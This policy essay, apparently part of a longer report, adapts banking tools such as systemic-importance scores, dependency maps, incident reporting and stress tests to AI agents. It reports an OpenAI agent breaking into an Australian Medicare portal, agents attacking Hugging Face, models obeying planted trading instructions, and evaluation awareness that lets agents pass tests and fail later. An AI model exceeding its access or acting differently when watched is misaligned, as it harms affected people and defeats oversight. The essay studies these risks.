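| Interconnectedness | 2,500 | 600 | 10 |
| Substitutability | 300 | 6,000 | 20 |
| Complexity | 1,000 | 50 | 500 |
| Cross-border reach | 2,000 | 340 | 20 |
| Average | 1,560 | 1,400 | 710 |
| Average with the Basel cap | 1,560 | 300 | 710 |

The fleet ranks first by size and the registry last, while ranking by substitutability reverses the order. The unweighted average puts the registry close behind the model, which seems about right because the registry's failure would stop 60% of the work that nobody else can take over.

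The last row shows the effect of a cap in the bank rules. In 2013 the Basel Committee found that substitutability was affecting the scores of banks that dominate payments, underwriting or custody more than it had intended, so it capped that category at 500. With the same cap, the registry loses 1,100 points and falls well below a fleet whose failure would hurt mainly its owner. A regulator who copied the formula exactly would therefore be more likely to overlook small, irreplaceable services. The cut-off would be unsuitable too, because it is meant for a sample of 75 or more banks. If ten equal providers made up a whole market, each would score 1,000.

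One could drop the average and designate any node that scores more than, say, 1,000 on either interconnectedness or substitutability. That would include the model and the registry but not the fleet. If the fleet ran a hospital chain, its failure could be a disaster for patients, but one organisation governs every agent in it, so ordinary hospital rules could deal with the problem.

The registry also complicates the objection that designation entrenches large firms. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, warns of compliance costs that only large AI laboratories can afford, and would keep the heaviest rules for the most important ones. This works fairly well in banking, because size counts towards the score and the banks on the list can usually pay. In an agent ecosystem, an important system can belong to a firm with little money. If designation costs £2 million a year, a developer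 with revenue of £5 billion spends 0.04% of it. A registry with revenue of £5 million spends 40%, and may have to sell itself to the developer, which would make the ecosystem more concentrated. Either the registry's users should share the cost, or the duties should be cheap, such as keeping a copy of the records with someone else.

### Measuring capability and measuring dependence

Five existing or proposed schemes offer tests of systemic importance. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act singles out general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers critical technology suppliers to financial firms, and Britain has a similar regime for "critical third parties". Mehta proposes a class of Systemically Important AI Institutions. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in 2025, propose entity-based regulation, which would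 apply to large AI developers as businesses rather than to each model or use.

| Scheme | What it covers | Main test | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 51 | A model | More than 10²⁵ operations of computing in training, or a decision by the European Commission | Mostly capability |
| DORA | A technology supplier to EU finance | The effects of its failure, who relies on it, and how easily they could switch | Dependence |
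| UK critical third parties | Particular services to UK finance | Whether disruption could threaten financial stability or confidence | Dependence |
| Mehta's tier | An AI laboratory | Capability footprint, concentration of computing power, or integration into other systems | Both |
| Entity-based regulation | An AI developer | For example, yearly spending on research and development | Capability, indirectly |

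Capability is what a system can do, and dependence is how much others would lose without it. They often go together, but an old, mediocre model may run inside thousands of agents while a more capable new one has no customers yet. An identity registry for agents trains no models and spends little on research, so neither Article 51 of the EU AI Act nor a test based on research spending would cover it. A test like the UK's regime for critical third parties would cover it if banks relied on it.

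Article 51 does allow some consideration of dependence. The Commission can designate a model below the computing threshold and may consider, among other factors, whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Providers may also argue that a model above the threshold should not be classified as having systemic risk. But the threshold is the only part of the test that applies automatically.

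It is also the easiest part to game. A developer can train a small model on the output of a large one and get much of the ability with a fraction of the computing. Dependence is harder to game, because a provider that wants a lower score has to lose customers or make it easier for them to leave, and a supervisor would welcome the second. A provider could still split its contracts among subsidiaries, which is a good reason to follow the Basel Committee and count the whole group. Banks also have an incentive to shrink for a few days in December, because their score uses year-end figures.

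A fixed threshold also becomes less useful over time, because as computing gets cheaper, more models cross 10²⁵ whether or not anyone relies on them. Mehta recommends thresholds that move with the most advanced systems, partly because developers find it harder to stay just below a moving threshold. The Basel score moves similarly, since it is a share of a total. But a relative measure can't detect a rise in risk that affects everyone equally. If every bank doubled in size, every score would stay the same. A supervisor could use shares to decide which nodes to watch, but would need absolute figures to see whether the ecosystem was becoming more fragile.

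Dependence cannot replace capability altogether, either. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an evaluation and had no customers, so they would have scored near zero on a measure of dependence. Mehta has this kind of risk in mind, since the proposal covers systems that laboratories use internally. Two lists with different duties would probably be better. A developer on the capability list would have to show that it can contain its agents, and a provider on the dependence list would have to show that its customers can survive without it. Some companies would be on both. Under Mehta's single class, a regulator would be unsure which of the two problems a laboratory was supposed to address.

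### Whether anyone has designated an AI provider

The dependence schemes have already produced lists. In November 2025 EU regulators named 19 technology firms as critical under DORA, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026). That deal, from January 2026, is meant to help British and European supervisors jointly oversee the same companies.

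Britain's first designations of critical third parties took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. On 17 November, the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026). None of the nine is a stand-alone AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and there had been no further round by early December. A parliamentary committee has suggested that the government may need to designate specific AI firms as finance uses more AI (Lewis Silkin, *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime*, 2026).

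Some models may come under the regime anyway, because Google develops models and the big clouds offer banks models from several developers. But the regulators oversee only the services that matter to the financial system, so designating a cloud provider doesn't automatically cover every model it sells.

The British rules also bear on moral hazard, which takes a slightly different form with AI. Public money could keep a bankrupt developer's servers running, so its investors might well hope for a rescue. But public money could not repair a compromised model, and Mehta notes that AI has no equivalent of the central bank that lends in a panic. Moral hazard among customers may be the bigger worry. A bank that knows three regulators are watching its cloud provider may decide it no longer needs a backup. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology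 providers* states that financial firms remain responsible for the risks from their suppliers. That is the right rule, but it works only if someone checks that firms have backups.

Designating systems quickly enough is a harder problem. The British regime came into force on 1 January 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime*, and the first designations came more than 18 months later. The Treasury's process for choosing a supplier takes about six months, according to Linklaters' *UK lays out six month process to choose critical third parties*. Developers can release several models in that time. Designating a service, such as a company's supply of models to banks, avoids repeating the process for each version. But to cover a start-up that becomes essential between reviews, a supervisor would need some power to designate it provisionally and hear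 objections afterwards.

Any test of dependence also requires data. EU financial firms have to keep registers of their technology contracts, which supervisors can use to see how many firms rely on the same supplier. Bank regulators spent decades building the reporting systems that let them measure interconnectedness, as Mehta acknowledges, and no equivalent measurements exist yet for AI.

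## Reporting and mapping the links between agents

Bank supervisors also lacked this kind of data until the American investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. Lehman's group then had nearly 3,000 legal entities and about 900,000 open derivatives (contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate). No regulator or other bank had a list of who stood to lose money.

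Part of the fear was about credit default swaps, derivatives that work much like insurance against a borrower's default. Some estimates put the swaps on Lehman's debt at $400 billion, and nobody knew who had sold them. When the contracts settled in October, sellers in the industry's main database paid only about $5.2 billion after netting, because many dealers had bought nearly as much protection as they had sold. A money market fund called the Reserve Primary Fund also turned out to hold $785 million of Lehman's debt. That was enough to push its share price below the $1 investors expected, and they rushed to withdraw from it and from similar funds.

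### What bank supervisors can now calculate

Regulators first had to agree on how to identify firms. If one bank listed a Lehman subsidiary under its full name and another used an abbreviation, a computer would treat the two names as different companies. The legal entity identifier, which the G20 endorsed in 2012, gives each firm a unique 20-character code. A public database records which firms own which, so a supervisor can add up everything that one group owes a bank, whichever subsidiaries signed the contracts. The code spread largely because regulators required it. From 2018, EU rules stopped investment firms from trading for corporate clients without one.

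Trade repositories are databases that collect reports of derivative contracts. A supervisor can use them to work out how much one firm owes another after netting, and to find firms that have sold far more protection than they have bought, as the insurer AIG had when the US government rescued it the day after Lehman failed. Repositories took years to become reliable. In the EU, both sides of a contract have to report it, and at first regulators couldn't match a large share of the reports.

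Large-exposure reports cover the borrowers that could hurt a bank most. Under the Basel rules, a bank reports any exposure worth at least 10% of its core capital, and generally can't let one exceed 25%. With these reports, a supervisor can simulate a borrower's failure, subtract the loss from each lender's capital, see which lenders fail, and repeat the calculation for them. The rules also count two borrowers as one if one's failure would probably bring down the other, even when they have different owners.

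### A dependency map for agents

A dependency map records which agents rely on which models, services and other agents. Its nodes are the agents, models, platforms and services, and the firms that run them. One company might start thousands of copies of an agent in a day, so a practical map would treat all the copies that do the same job as one node. The links are of six main types:

- **shared model**, where agents run on the same foundation model;
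- **tool**, where an agent needs an outside service to act, such as one that runs code;
- **data**, where an agent reads a source that someone else can corrupt;
- **cloud**, where agents or services run in the same data centres;
- **delegation**, where one agent gives another a task and perhaps some of its permissions;
- **payment**, where one agent owes another money or goods.

For each node, a report would need to state the legal owner, the node's job, its model and version, where it runs, what it is allowed to do and who can shut it down. For each link, it would give the two nodes it connects, the type of link, how much traffic it carries, and whether a substitute is ready and how quickly it could take over.

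Suppose a bank has an agent that pays suppliers. It runs on model A, and the bank keeps a version on model B, from a different developer, in case model A fails. Both versions use an outside service to check that each payee is genuine. The relevant part of the map looks like this:

| Node | Relies on | Type of link | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment agent | Model A | Shared model | Model B |
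| Payment agent | Payee checker | Tool | None |
| Payee checker | Model A | Shared model | None |

The bank's own records contain only the first two rows, so they don't show the flaw in its backup plan. To make a payment, the bank needs the payee checker and either model A or model B. But the payee checker itself needs model A, as the third row shows. If model A fails, the bank can't pay anyone, even if it switches to model B.

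This matters more when many banks have the same problem. Suppose 40 banks report, and 10 of them name model A as their only model. The other 30 use different models, but 25 of them also use the payee checker, which depends on model A. A supervisor who counts only direct links will expect a failure of model A to stop payments at 10 banks, when it would actually stop them at 35.

### Records a supervisor could start from

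The closest thing to such a map today is the register of information, a record of technology contracts that EU financial firms keep under DORA. It records which business functions each contract supports and how hard the supplier would be to replace. For critical or important functions, the firm must also list the subcontractors that underpin the service, ranked by their place in the supply chain. In the example, the payee checker would have rank 1 and the developer of model A rank 2, so a properly completed register would show the hidden dependency.

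Completing a register properly is hard. In a 2024 trial with about 1,000 firms, only 6.5% of the registers passed all the data checks, although many of the others failed only a few. Because the register covers contracts, it may also omit a free tool that an engineer downloaded or a delegation that an agent arranged for itself.

Identifiers for agents would help with delegation. *IDs for AI Systems* (Alan Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, its own identifier, much as a registration number identifies one aircraft. Anyone about to deal with the system could look up its safety certificates or past incidents, and an investigator would know whom to contact. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) adds ways to tie an agent's actions to a legally responsible person or company. Reid and colleagues list identity standards among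 the missing infrastructure that other controls depend on.

An agent identifier would have to work for agents that may last only minutes and start copies of themselves, while the bank code identifies companies, which usually last for years. It would probably make sense to register the company and the deployment, and to keep the identifiers of individual instances in logs that an investigator can search later. As with the bank code, adoption would depend on someone refusing to deal with agents that had no identifier. A payment network could refuse them more easily than a regulator could find every unregistered agent.

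Firms could also supply data from their own registers. Nagaraj and Lee propose that each firm keep a register of its agents and sort them into tiers by autonomy, reversibility and blast radius. Autonomy is the number of steps an agent takes between human checks, and reversibility is how far the firm can undo the results. Blast radius is how many records, accounts, systems or dollars a harmful action can reach. An agent that makes irreversible payments with little review belongs in a higher tier than one that drafts internal memos, even if both run on the same model. The register would also list the shared model, prompt templates, tool definitions and document collections, with version numbers. Nagaraj and Lee designed this for a single firm, but if firms used the same names for the shared items, a supervisor could combine their registers.

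Published indexes are less useful for mapping links between agents. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), by Stephen Casper and colleagues, documented 67 agent systems from public information and correspondence with developers. Fewer than one in five had a published safety policy. Such an index can show which model a product runs on, but not which firms have deployed the product or what they use it for.

### Reports from AI laboratories

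Mehta's proposal covers systems that AI laboratories use internally, which would not appear in registers of customers' contracts. It adapts an early-warning design with three roles. Finders, who include a laboratory's own testers, outside researchers and government evaluators, discover problems. A coordinator, which would be a government clearing house, ranks their reports by severity and passes each to a group of defenders. Separate groups would deal with cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, loss of control and model theft, and each would have agreed in advance on emergency measures such as cutting off network access. The groups would be independent of the laboratories whose reports they handle.

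A report would describe where the system is in use, the evidence of what it can do, and its security, along with several risk scores. The coordinator would look for patterns across six kinds of channel that link laboratories:

- shared model architectures or checkpoints (saved versions of a model);
- overlapping training data;
- common computing and cloud providers;
- shared evaluation suites and agent-building frameworks;
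- common outside tools;
- staff who move between laboratories.

A correlation signal flags a pattern that no laboratory could detect from its own results, such as the same class of jailbreak working at two or more laboratories within a reporting window, or several laboratories crossing the same danger threshold within one period.

Coincidence can trigger the jailbreak rule. Suppose each class of jailbreak has a 20% chance of working at each of five laboratories in any month, independently of the other laboratories. A given class will work at two or more laboratories in about 26% of months. If the coordinator tracks ten such classes, at least one signal will fire in about 95% of months even though nothing connects the laboratories. The coordinator would need to know how often each jailbreak usually works and react only to an unusual cluster. It would also need laboratories to test equally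 hard, since a laboratory that doesn't look for jailbreaks will never set off the signal.

Mehta proposes a voluntary pilot in the United States because neither agency suggested as coordinator can compel laboratories to report AI incidents. A laboratory with an embarrassing incident to report could therefore decline to take part.

### Why agents are harder to map than banks

Links between agents often have none of the properties that help supervisors trace bank loans. A bank loan has a contract, usually lasts for months or years, and appears in both parties' accounts. If one party leaves it out of a report, a supervisor can find it in the other's report.

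Many links between agents form and disappear during a task. Suppose an agent contacts 200 other agents or services a day, for five minutes each. It would have about 0.7 links open at any moment on average, so a snapshot at the end of a quarter would probably show one link or none, although the agent makes 73,000 a year. A supervisor would learn more from a report of the services the agent has permission to contact, since these permissions change less often. This report would still miss links nobody authorised, like those between OpenAI's agents before the Hugging Face attack. Reading data directly from transaction systems could catch more of the short-lived links.

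A record of technical connections would miss the many links that consist of ordinary language, such as a supplier's email that changes an agent's plan or the persuasion between agents that Nagaraj and Lee describe. Reed and colleagues note that agents can also recruit other agents, including untrustworthy ones, to help with a task, so a firm may not know in advance who its suppliers are.

It is hard to find out what even ordinary suppliers rely on. According to Reed and colleagues, companies in the AI supply chain often don't share what they know about risks, probably to protect commercial secrets, and some risks appear only when one company's technology is combined with another's. A bank can ask the payee checker which model it uses, but the checker may refuse to answer, or may buy the service from a company that won't tell it.

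The Bank of England and FCA survey shows how little firms know even about their direct suppliers. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that only 24% of respondents had deep knowledge of outside systems, compared with 77% for systems built in-house. Some 81% relied on contracts and suppliers' assurances, and 54% named applying their usual risk checks to suppliers' models as a difficulty in governing AI. Critical dependence on outside suppliers was a high or severe concern for 40% at present and for 63% over the next one to three years.

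These figures are firms' own assessments and may be too high, because claiming "deep knowledge" is flattering. Firms also can't report what their agents connect to if they don't monitor them. DIGIT reports that 94% of the firms that completed the full survey had company-wide AI policies, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring.

### The late report to Australia

A supervisor needs reports of failures that have happened as well as a map of where failures could spread. In June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into the Medicare statistics portal of another, Services Australia. It retrieved both public and non-public data, although OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. The agent created its link to the portal during the task, so a map drawn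 up beforehand would not have included it.

The Prime Minister's office did not hear about the Medicare breach for 92 days. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces the delay, drawing on documents tabled in parliament. The breach happened on 19 June, Australian time, and OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, 54 days later, during a review of billions of past runs. OpenAI took another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. On 10 September it emailed an address where members of the public can report security flaws. Services Australia read the email the next day, but the news took nine days from the email's arrival to reach the Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security officials.

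According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), OpenAI had wanted to finish its investigation before sending a detailed account, and has said that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. The company apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Wanting to finish an investigation first is a common explanation for late reporting, which is why many incident-reporting rules ask for a brief first notice within a few days and a full report later.

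A rule requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have brought the first email forward by about 26 days. The longest delay was the 54 days before OpenAI noticed, which only better monitoring could have shortened. The rule also would not have shortened the last nine days, because the government had no designated office where a company could report that its agent had broken into a public system.

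Government agencies can be slow to report too. An audit found that Services Australia reported 165 data breaches to the privacy regulator between 2018–19 and 2024–25, 117 of them at least 50 days after learning of the breach (iTnews, *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*). These breaches fell under an existing legal reporting scheme, so a new duty to report may achieve little unless someone enforces it.

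In November 2026 the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the incident. One is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which would cover misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents (Bot Mutiny, *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach*, 2026). But the review creates no new duty and gives no start date (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026).

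### What reporting costs

The most obvious drawback of reporting is the paperwork. In the British survey, almost half of the firms reported ten or fewer AI systems, while the ten firms with the most systems accounted for 43% of all those reported, so the burden would fall mainly on firms that can afford it. Firms rated only about 7% of their systems as highly material. A supervisor could cut the number of full reports by about 93% by requiring them only for those systems.

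However, that cut might remove the most useful entries. Each of the 25 banks in the example could reasonably regard the payee checker as a minor tool. It is important because of how many banks use it and which model it runs on, and no single bank can see either fact. It would be better to ask for a one-line entry on every outside supplier and a full report only on the important systems.

Reporting requirements can also discourage firms from monitoring for problems. Reed and colleagues point out that a firm that monitors thoroughly produces evidence that a regulator can use against it, while a firm that monitors very little can plead ignorance. American aviation has a partial solution. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential scheme run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty for it. A similar scheme covering AI agents might bring in more reports of near misses,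 though it shouldn't excuse recklessness.

Privacy is easier to protect if firms report the links between agents rather than logs of agents' actions, which could reveal what someone buys, which illnesses they ask about and who they pay. A map only has to show that one company's agents rely on another's service, so firms can keep the records of individual actions unless an investigator has grounds to request them. Mehta would similarly exclude model weights, user data and sensitive commercial information from the laboratories' reports. A government could still misuse the information it receives, and limiting that risk depends on the supervisor's legal powers.

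Security is the hardest risk to reduce, because a good map also helps attackers choose targets. Someone who stole the map in the example would learn that attacking a single small company could stop payments at 25 banks that don't use model A, and at any of the other ten that use the same checker. Regulators' databases do attract thieves. In 2016 hackers broke into the system that American companies use to file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and traders made more than $4 million by trading on the stolen reports before they became public.

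A supervisor could limit the damage from a theft by leaving out passwords, network addresses and other details an attacker would need, and by keeping the names of firms separate from the links. It could also tell each firm only about its own hidden dependencies, so the bank in the example would learn that its backup relies on model A but not which other banks have the same weakness.

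## Stress tests for populations of agents

A dependency map shows which agents rely on the same model, but not what they would do if it failed. Bank supervisors used a stress test to address a similar problem in early 2009. They knew roughly what the largest American banks owned, but investors doubted that the banks could survive a deeper recession and were reluctant to lend to any of them.

### How regulators tested American banks in 2009

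The Federal Reserve and other regulators tested the 19 largest banking groups, which held about two-thirds of the assets in the American banking system. They took five steps that most later tests have copied:

1. They wrote a scenario, a recession worse than most forecasters expected. The economy would shrink by 3.3% in 2009, unemployment would average 10.3% in 2010, and house prices would fall by 22% and then by another 7%.
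2. Each bank projected its losses and income over two years of this recession, and supervisors checked and adjusted the figures. The projected losses came to about $600 billion.
3. The regulators set a pass mark. At the end of 2010, each bank still had to have common equity, the capital that absorbs losses first, worth at least 4% of its risk-weighted assets.
4. They published the results, bank by bank, on 7 May 2009.
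5. They attached a consequence. Ten banks fell short, by about $75 billion in total, and had six months to raise the money. The government promised to supply whatever investors would not.

Nine of the ten managed without that promise. The regulators' "more adverse" scenario underestimated unemployment, assuming 8.9% for 2009 when the actual average was 9.3%. The test still helped because it replaced rumours about the banks with figures, and because a bank that failed it had somewhere to get the money.

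The 2009 test applied the same hypothetical recession to each bank but largely ignored how the banks' responses would affect one another. For example, several could have planned to sell the same bonds. A system-wide exercise includes these reactions. In the Bank of England's first system-wide exploratory scenario, which ended in 2024, about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms described what they would do during ten days of market turmoil. The Bank combined their answers, estimated the effect on markets and asked the firms to respond again. It found that some funds were counting on loans that banks didn't intend to make, which a test of one firm would have missed. The exercise did not pass or fail individual firms, because its aim was to learn how the system behaves.

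Both exercises were scenario tests, which combine several shocks into one story. A sensitivity test makes one change, such as raising interest rates by two percentage points, and holds everything else constant. A reverse stress test starts from a failure, such as a bank running out of cash, and works back to the scenarios that could cause it.

### What a test of agents would involve

A test of agents would need contributions from several companies, because no firm in the supply chain that Reed and colleagues describe sees the whole system. The developer would provide the exact version of the model in use, and each firm would contribute its agent, set up with the same instructions, tools and permissions it has in real use. The supervisor would build a simulated environment with invented customers, suppliers and payment systems. To protect their trade secrets, firms could run the agents on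 their own computers and connect them to the simulation.

The supervisor could then apply one of three shocks:

| Shock | How to apply it | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty model update | The developer swaps in a version with a planted fault and doesn't tell the firms | Harmful actions before anyone notices, and time taken to restore the old version |
| Provider outage | The developer cuts off the model for, say, eight hours | Share of essential tasks still completed, and load on the backups |
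| False signal | The supervisor puts a false item into a source that all the agents read | How many agents react in the same way, and the effect on everyone else |

In a system-wide financial stress test, managers have to guess what they would do in a crisis. A supervisor testing AI agents would have a large advantage, because it could put the agents themselves through a simulated crisis a hundred times, changing one detail at a time. It would still have to guess only how human staff would react, such as how quickly someone would switch an agent off.

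A population of agents should fail the test if a service people need stops working, for example if more than 1% of urgent payments arrive a day late, even if every agent behaved flawlessly. A few mistakes by agents shouldn't count as failure if the payments still arrive on time. The supervisor should run each agent alone and then all of them together, because the difference between the results shows how much of the harm comes from interaction.

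After a failed test, the supervisor might require a working substitute for a shared service, a slower roll-out of model updates, human approval above a spending limit, or larger buffers. But it should be more hesitant than the regulators of 2009 to require anything expensive. *Agentic Trading* (2026) regards simulations of many interacting agents as better suited to generating hypotheses than to predicting market behavior. A simulated failure is a good reason to look for the same weakness in the real system, but on its own it justifies only inexpensive remedies.

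### An invented test, from shock to remedy

In a hypothetical stress test, 100 hospitals each have an agent that orders supplies. Every hospital uses 10 pallets of intravenous fluid a week and keeps another 10 in reserve. Factories send the distributors 1,000 pallets a week, and the distributors have 500 more in their warehouses. The hospitals pass if none runs out. The shock is a false notice that a large factory has closed, which appears in a news feed that all the agents read.

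When each agent runs alone, it triples its order to 30 pallets. The distributors can easily fill that order, so every agent passes. A human buyer might well have done the same.

When all 100 agents run together, they order 3,000 pallets, but only 1,500 are available. The 50 quickest agents get 30 pallets each and the other 50 get nothing. The slower hospitals use up their reserves during the week. The notice seems correct because the warehouses are empty, so every agent orders 30 pallets again, and if the same agents are quickest, they take the next delivery too. Half the hospitals run out of fluid after seven days, although no factory has stopped and the other half have 1,500 pallets in their storerooms.

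The supervisor then repeats the test with one change at a time. First, half the hospitals switch to a different model, which reacts less strongly and orders 20 pallets. Total orders are still 2,500, so the hospitals fail again. Next, the supervisor adds a limit of 15 pallets a week unless a pharmacist approves more. All the orders arrive in the first week, but about a third of the hospitals get nothing in the second. If those hospitals keep missing out, they run short midway through the third week. The limit gives someone about ten more days to phone the factory.

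In the last run, the distributors fill every hospital's usual order before any extra ones, and divide the fluid equally if there isn't enough. No hospital runs out. The remedy is therefore a rule for a few distributors, with no changes to any agent or model.

The supervisor should also test the rule with a true notice. If a factory that makes 300 of the 1,000 weekly pallets really closed, every hospital's supplies would last five weeks under the rule. Agents taught to ignore such notices would have passed the original test but left the hospitals unprepared for a real shortage.

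### What experiments have found

Researchers have tried parts of this in simulated financial markets. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) came closest to the false-signal test. It simulated a one-asset market in which some traders were language models and the rest traded at random. The language models could see an accurate estimate of the asset's value. When they also read ordinary market commentary, the price stayed closer to the true value than it did with random traders alone.

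Ross and colleagues then gave every model eight comments claiming that the estimate was 25–30% too high. With no random traders left, the average pricing error reached five to seven times the baseline. Every order had pushed the price towards the true value under ordinary commentary. Under the false commentary, that share fell to 68% with Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the last of which is below the 50% expected by chance. However, the comments also included instructions to trade on the lower figure, so the experiment partly measured whether the models would obey instructions in the news, which an attacker could include but an ordinary rumour would not contain.

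In a separate experiment, Ross and colleagues gave seven models the same 64 market situations. They removed the part of each model's response explained by the gap between price and value, then compared what was left. More capable models behaved more alike, and sharing a developer made no significant difference to how alike two models were. Seven models are too few to settle the matter, but if the pattern holds, buying from several developers protects a system less than a dependency map would suggest.

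The Federal Reserve experiment on herding looks more reassuring at first, because the models relied on their own information more often than human professionals did. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2026) asked language models to trade an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each trader saw the earlier trades and received a private signal that was right 70% of the time. The experiment used 32 simulated agents in four sessions of eight rounds, and the main results are averages across four models.

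In one version, informative news was rare, so the dealer who set the price reacted cautiously to each trade. A trader who noticed a run of purchases could profit by herding, which here meant buying regardless of their private signal. The models had a profitable opportunity to herd in 37% of their decisions but never took it, while the professionals herded in about 6% of theirs.

The models' explanations show that they avoided herding because they overlooked useful information. In one round the price was 62, and Claude 3.7 calculated that the asset was worth 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one. It had ignored the earlier trades. Had it accounted for them, it would have valued the asset at 96 or 83, so buying was right in both cases. When Hansen and Lee added guidance on maximising profit, the models herded in 47% of decisions, so a bank that instructed its trading agents well could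 get more herding than the experiment first suggested.

Small changes in presentation also affected the models' decisions. When green meant good news and red meant bad news, the models followed their signals 98.5% of the time. When Hansen and Lee swapped the colours, that figure fell to 51%, and the models did the opposite of what the signals implied in a quarter of decisions.

Hansen and Lee studied individual decisions and did not try to model a realistic market. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), language models traded with one another in an auction where both buyers and sellers named prices. Their prices settled at the competitive level less reliably than prices do when people trade.

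The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank launched *Project Logos* (2026) on 4 June. The project puts agents based on language models in charge of investment portfolios in a simulated market and compares them with managers that follow fixed rules. The three institutions want to find out what makes the agents' decisions more or less alike, whether the agents amplify stress, and which interventions help. BIS plans to produce a working simulation and a report, but has not announced any results.

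### An index of how alike AI traders are

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (a different work from the ESRB committee's report of the same name), propose a "Macroprudential AI Stress Test". It would simulate extreme errors in the signals that AI systems share, measure how similar firms' models are, follow the first losses through to the further losses they cause, and add capital surcharges for models that are too alike. Supervisors would track the danger between tests with an AI Monoculture Index, which multiplies three factors:

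- φ, the share of institutions that use AI, which Meng and Chen put at about 0.70 by looking at how similar large American investors' portfolios have become;
- ρ, the similarity of the AI systems' signals, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), estimated at 0.60 because returns vary less among firms that use AI than among other firms;
- β, how strongly a wrong price changes the thing it is supposed to measure, as when a low share price makes it harder for a company to borrow, estimated at 0.28 from how long gaps between price and value last.

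The index is therefore 0.70 × 0.60 × 0.28, or about 0.12. To estimate losses, Meng and Chen divide it by a measure of how far trades move prices. If the result is r, extreme losses are 1/(1 − r) times as large as they would be without AI. They estimate that r is between 0.15 and 0.35, which would make extreme losses 18–54% larger.

Under the formula, the same index value can correspond to quite different losses, depending on how easily trades move prices. The inputs are also uncertain. Portfolios can become more alike for reasons other than AI, and Meng and Chen acknowledge that their estimate of β may partly reflect traders' normal learning from prices.

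A more basic limitation is that the index is zero whenever β is zero. If every hospital's agent ran on the same model, an outage could stop them all without any feedback from prices, and the index would still be zero. The index may be useful for trading agents, but a supervisor of other agents would need a different measure.

### What became of the British call for AI stress tests

In *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published on 20 January, the UK Treasury Committee called on the Bank of England and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks caused by AI. The committee set no deadline for the tests. It did set a deadline of the end of 2026 for other measures, including FCA guidance on consumer protection (Insurance Journal, *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say*, 2026).

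In its reply of 1 April, the Bank of England agreed that stress tests were valuable but rejected the committee's accusation that it was waiting to see what happened. It said it was adding AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests and working with other countries on simulations of herding among trading agents.

According to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), the industry rehearsed in October for the disruption of a global cloud provider, and the authorities scheduled a December exercise on several simultaneous AI-related incidents. The Bank's 2027 operational resilience test will include a scenario involving the most capable AI models and will examine how firms and the wider sector respond to disruption and restore their services.

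That tests how firms cope with attacks and outages, but it would not necessarily show how their own agents react to one another, which a system-wide exercise could. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reports that AI is one option for the Bank's next system-wide exercise, after the current one on private markets ends in 2027, but that the Bank has not decided.

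### Why agents could pass a test and fail later

Unlike the loans in a bank's stress test, an AI model might recognise that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use. The results imply that the best model, given one transcript of each kind, would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

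An agent that recognises a stress test may behave more carefully than it does in normal use. Volkswagen's diesel cars cut their emissions when their software detected a test, and researchers exposed this by measuring the exhaust on the road. Testers of agents could similarly replay real traffic or, where little is at stake, run short drills on the live system, such as cutting off a model for ten minutes. Evaluation awareness could distort a test that uses a false notice, because an agent that suspects a test has good reason to doubt the notice. It matters less when the test takes the agent's own model offline, since the agent can then do nothing to improve its behaviour.

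Attackers create a different difficulty because they can wait until a system is weak. Supervisors can learn something from past recessions, which nobody times to hit banks at their weakest. Nagaraj and Lee treat a bad update as a random shock, but in their model of an attack, the attacker chooses the timing and the target. Someone who wanted to hurt the hospitals would post the notice when the warehouses were nearly empty. In their model, better detection can also lead an attacker to choose irreversible harm, so success in one test might make a different attack more likely.

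A supervisor could have people or agents play the attacker. *Stablecoin Design with Adversarial-Robust Multi-Agent Systems via Trust-Weighted Signal Aggregation* (2026) suggests that agents can find strategies that a fixed scenario would leave out. But the agents are slow, taking 45–90 seconds for each step of a simulation that a conventional model completes in milliseconds. The researchers therefore used language models to discover scenarios and faster imitations of those models for the large runs.

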